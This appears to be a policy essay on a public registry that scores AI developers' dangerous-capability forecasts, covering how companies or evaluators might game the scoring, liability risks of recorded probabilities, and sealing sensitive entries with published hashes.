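**An evaluator could make its record look better by adding easy calls.** Suppose it gets 2 of 10 difficult calls wrong. Adding 40 correct calls about small, weak models would cut its error rate from 20% to 4%, and a claim of 95% confidence would look accurate. Such calls are easy to produce. The Frontier Model Forum describes "relative" assessments, in which a developer clears a new model because it is less capable than one already judged safe. The registry should require an entry for every release and every threshold, and score each against a control group's forecast, so that obvious calls add almost nothing to the score. Evaluators should also note when a call relies on an earlier model's clearance, because an error about that model could undermine both calls.

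**A company could word a claim so that it would survive almost any retest.** For example, "The model cannot independently carry out every step of a biological attack" could hold even if the model gave a novice a great deal of help. The registry could show each claim to the control group before anyone sees the test results, and should send the claim back if the group is already 99% sure that it is true. It should also reject wording narrower than the threshold in the company's framework. Companies could respond by making their frameworks vaguer, in which case the registry would need to write the claim itself. Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions.

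**Hedging.** An evaluator who is 97% sure that a model lacks a dangerous capability might report 85% to make a future error less embarrassing. Under the logarithmic score, this raises the expected penalty from 0.13 to 0.21, but someone who mainly wants to avoid a review may accept the worse score. Requiring stronger safeguards when the reported chance of danger is 15% would be a better deterrent. The developer should also use the same number in its system card, so that it can't express more certainty to customers than to the registry.

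**Influencing whoever makes the ruling.** A developer that chooses and pays the retesters will tend to get lenient ones. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) tested a remedy on factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where each factory normally hired its own auditor. In the experiment, researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

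A registry could work the same way. New York's act already charges large developers a share of its office's costs, which provides a legal model for a common fund. The EU code normally lets a company delay publication of outside evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. Random assignment would help less here, though, because far fewer people can test for weapons-related abilities than can measure smoke, and many of them have worked for the companies.

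A developer could escape scoring by declaring that every model has reached the danger threshold. This is the least harmful distortion, since the developer would then have to apply the safeguards. If developers had to attach a probability to these verdicts too, the registry could score them. The EU's rule on unreached tiers also means that a developer always has below-threshold calls to make.

A developer with a worsening record might cut its system cards to the legal minimum. In a voluntary registry, the careful companies would expose their errors while the others appeared to have made none. The registry should therefore list every major model and show a blank where a developer has refused to make an entry. Medical journals had leverage over researchers who wanted to publish in them, and governments that buy AI have similar leverage because they could refuse to buy a model with blanks in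 its record.

### Recorded doubts as evidence in court

Company lawyers would have a serious objection to keeping this record. Suppose a developer records a 4% chance that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and releases it without extra safeguards. If someone then uses the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers will show the jury that number. The developer's lawyers would naturally advise it to record nothing, or only what can't be used against it.

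The state laws offer limited protection. Both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest forecast that proves wrong should fall under that exception. New York's act also does not let private citizens sue over violations. But it leaves other legal remedies intact, so victims could still sue for negligence and use the entry as evidence.

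The threat of lawsuits changed how credit rating agencies behaved. In July 2010, Congress removed an exemption that had protected the agencies from being sued as experts over ratings quoted in bond prospectuses. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. Certain bonds were required to have ratings in their prospectuses, so the market for those bonds froze until the SEC waived the requirement days later. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that after the law passed, the agencies also issued lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative to investors. AI developers might react to the threat of lawsuits in the same way.

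One reply is that a company's unpublished doubts can still come out, because courts can order it to hand over internal emails and test results. A company that privately estimated 4% while publicly implying zero would then look worse than one that had published the estimate. A recorded number can also help the company's defense by showing that it considered the risk and acted reasonably. This is true, but a cautious lawyer could answer that the company should avoid estimating a number at all.

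A narrow legal protection seems more promising. US law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, which helps investigators speak frankly about causes. Lawmakers could similarly bar courts from treating a registry probability as proof of fault. The protection should cover only the probability, not the test results behind it, or companies could hide damaging facts by putting them in an entry. It should also lapse if the company didn't believe the probability it reported. The EU code partly follows this approach, since under it reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

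Without such a law, a voluntary registry would probably get its best numbers from outside evaluators, who have less to lose in court than the company that released the model.

### Sealing an entry

Some entries would be dangerous to publish. An account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could guide an attacker, and a 30% chance that a released model has crossed a threshold might encourage people to try. The developer can still prove later what it recorded at the time:

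1. It writes the complete entry and adds a long random number.
2. It computes a hash of the text, the same kind of short code that could identify a model's weights.
3. The registry publishes the code and the date.
4. At the horizon, the developer releases the text and the random number. Anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches.

The random number prevents outsiders from guessing an entry from its code. Without it, if evaluators choose from eight permitted probabilities and the rest of the entry follows a standard form, an outsider could compute all eight codes and see which one matches.

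A developer could also cheat by sealing eight versions of an entry, one for each probability, and later opening whichever scores best. The registry should accept only one hash per determination. If the developer refuses to open an entry, the registry should give it the worst available score, that of a wrong call made at 99.9% confidence. Nobody can tell from a hash whether the sealed claim is clear enough to score, so someone with clearance needs to read the entry when the developer submits it.

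Some details will still be dangerous at the horizon. The developer could seal each field separately, then reveal the probability and the claim while keeping the elicitation method secret. For the most sensitive entries, only a regulator or a cleared panel would see the text, and the public would get the model's name, the dates, the ruling and the score. The score would reveal the probability, since a logarithmic penalty of 0.05 for a correct call corresponds to a probability of 95%. If that is a problem, the panel could publish an average score over several entries instead.

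Publishing a hash would fit the existing laws fairly well. EU signatories already give the AI Office their model reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them, so they could publish a hash of the same file. California and New York let developers redact their public reports for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, but require them to keep the redacted text for five years. A hash published alongside the redacted report would let a regulator confirm that the stored text was the original. A judge could still order the developer to produce that text in court.
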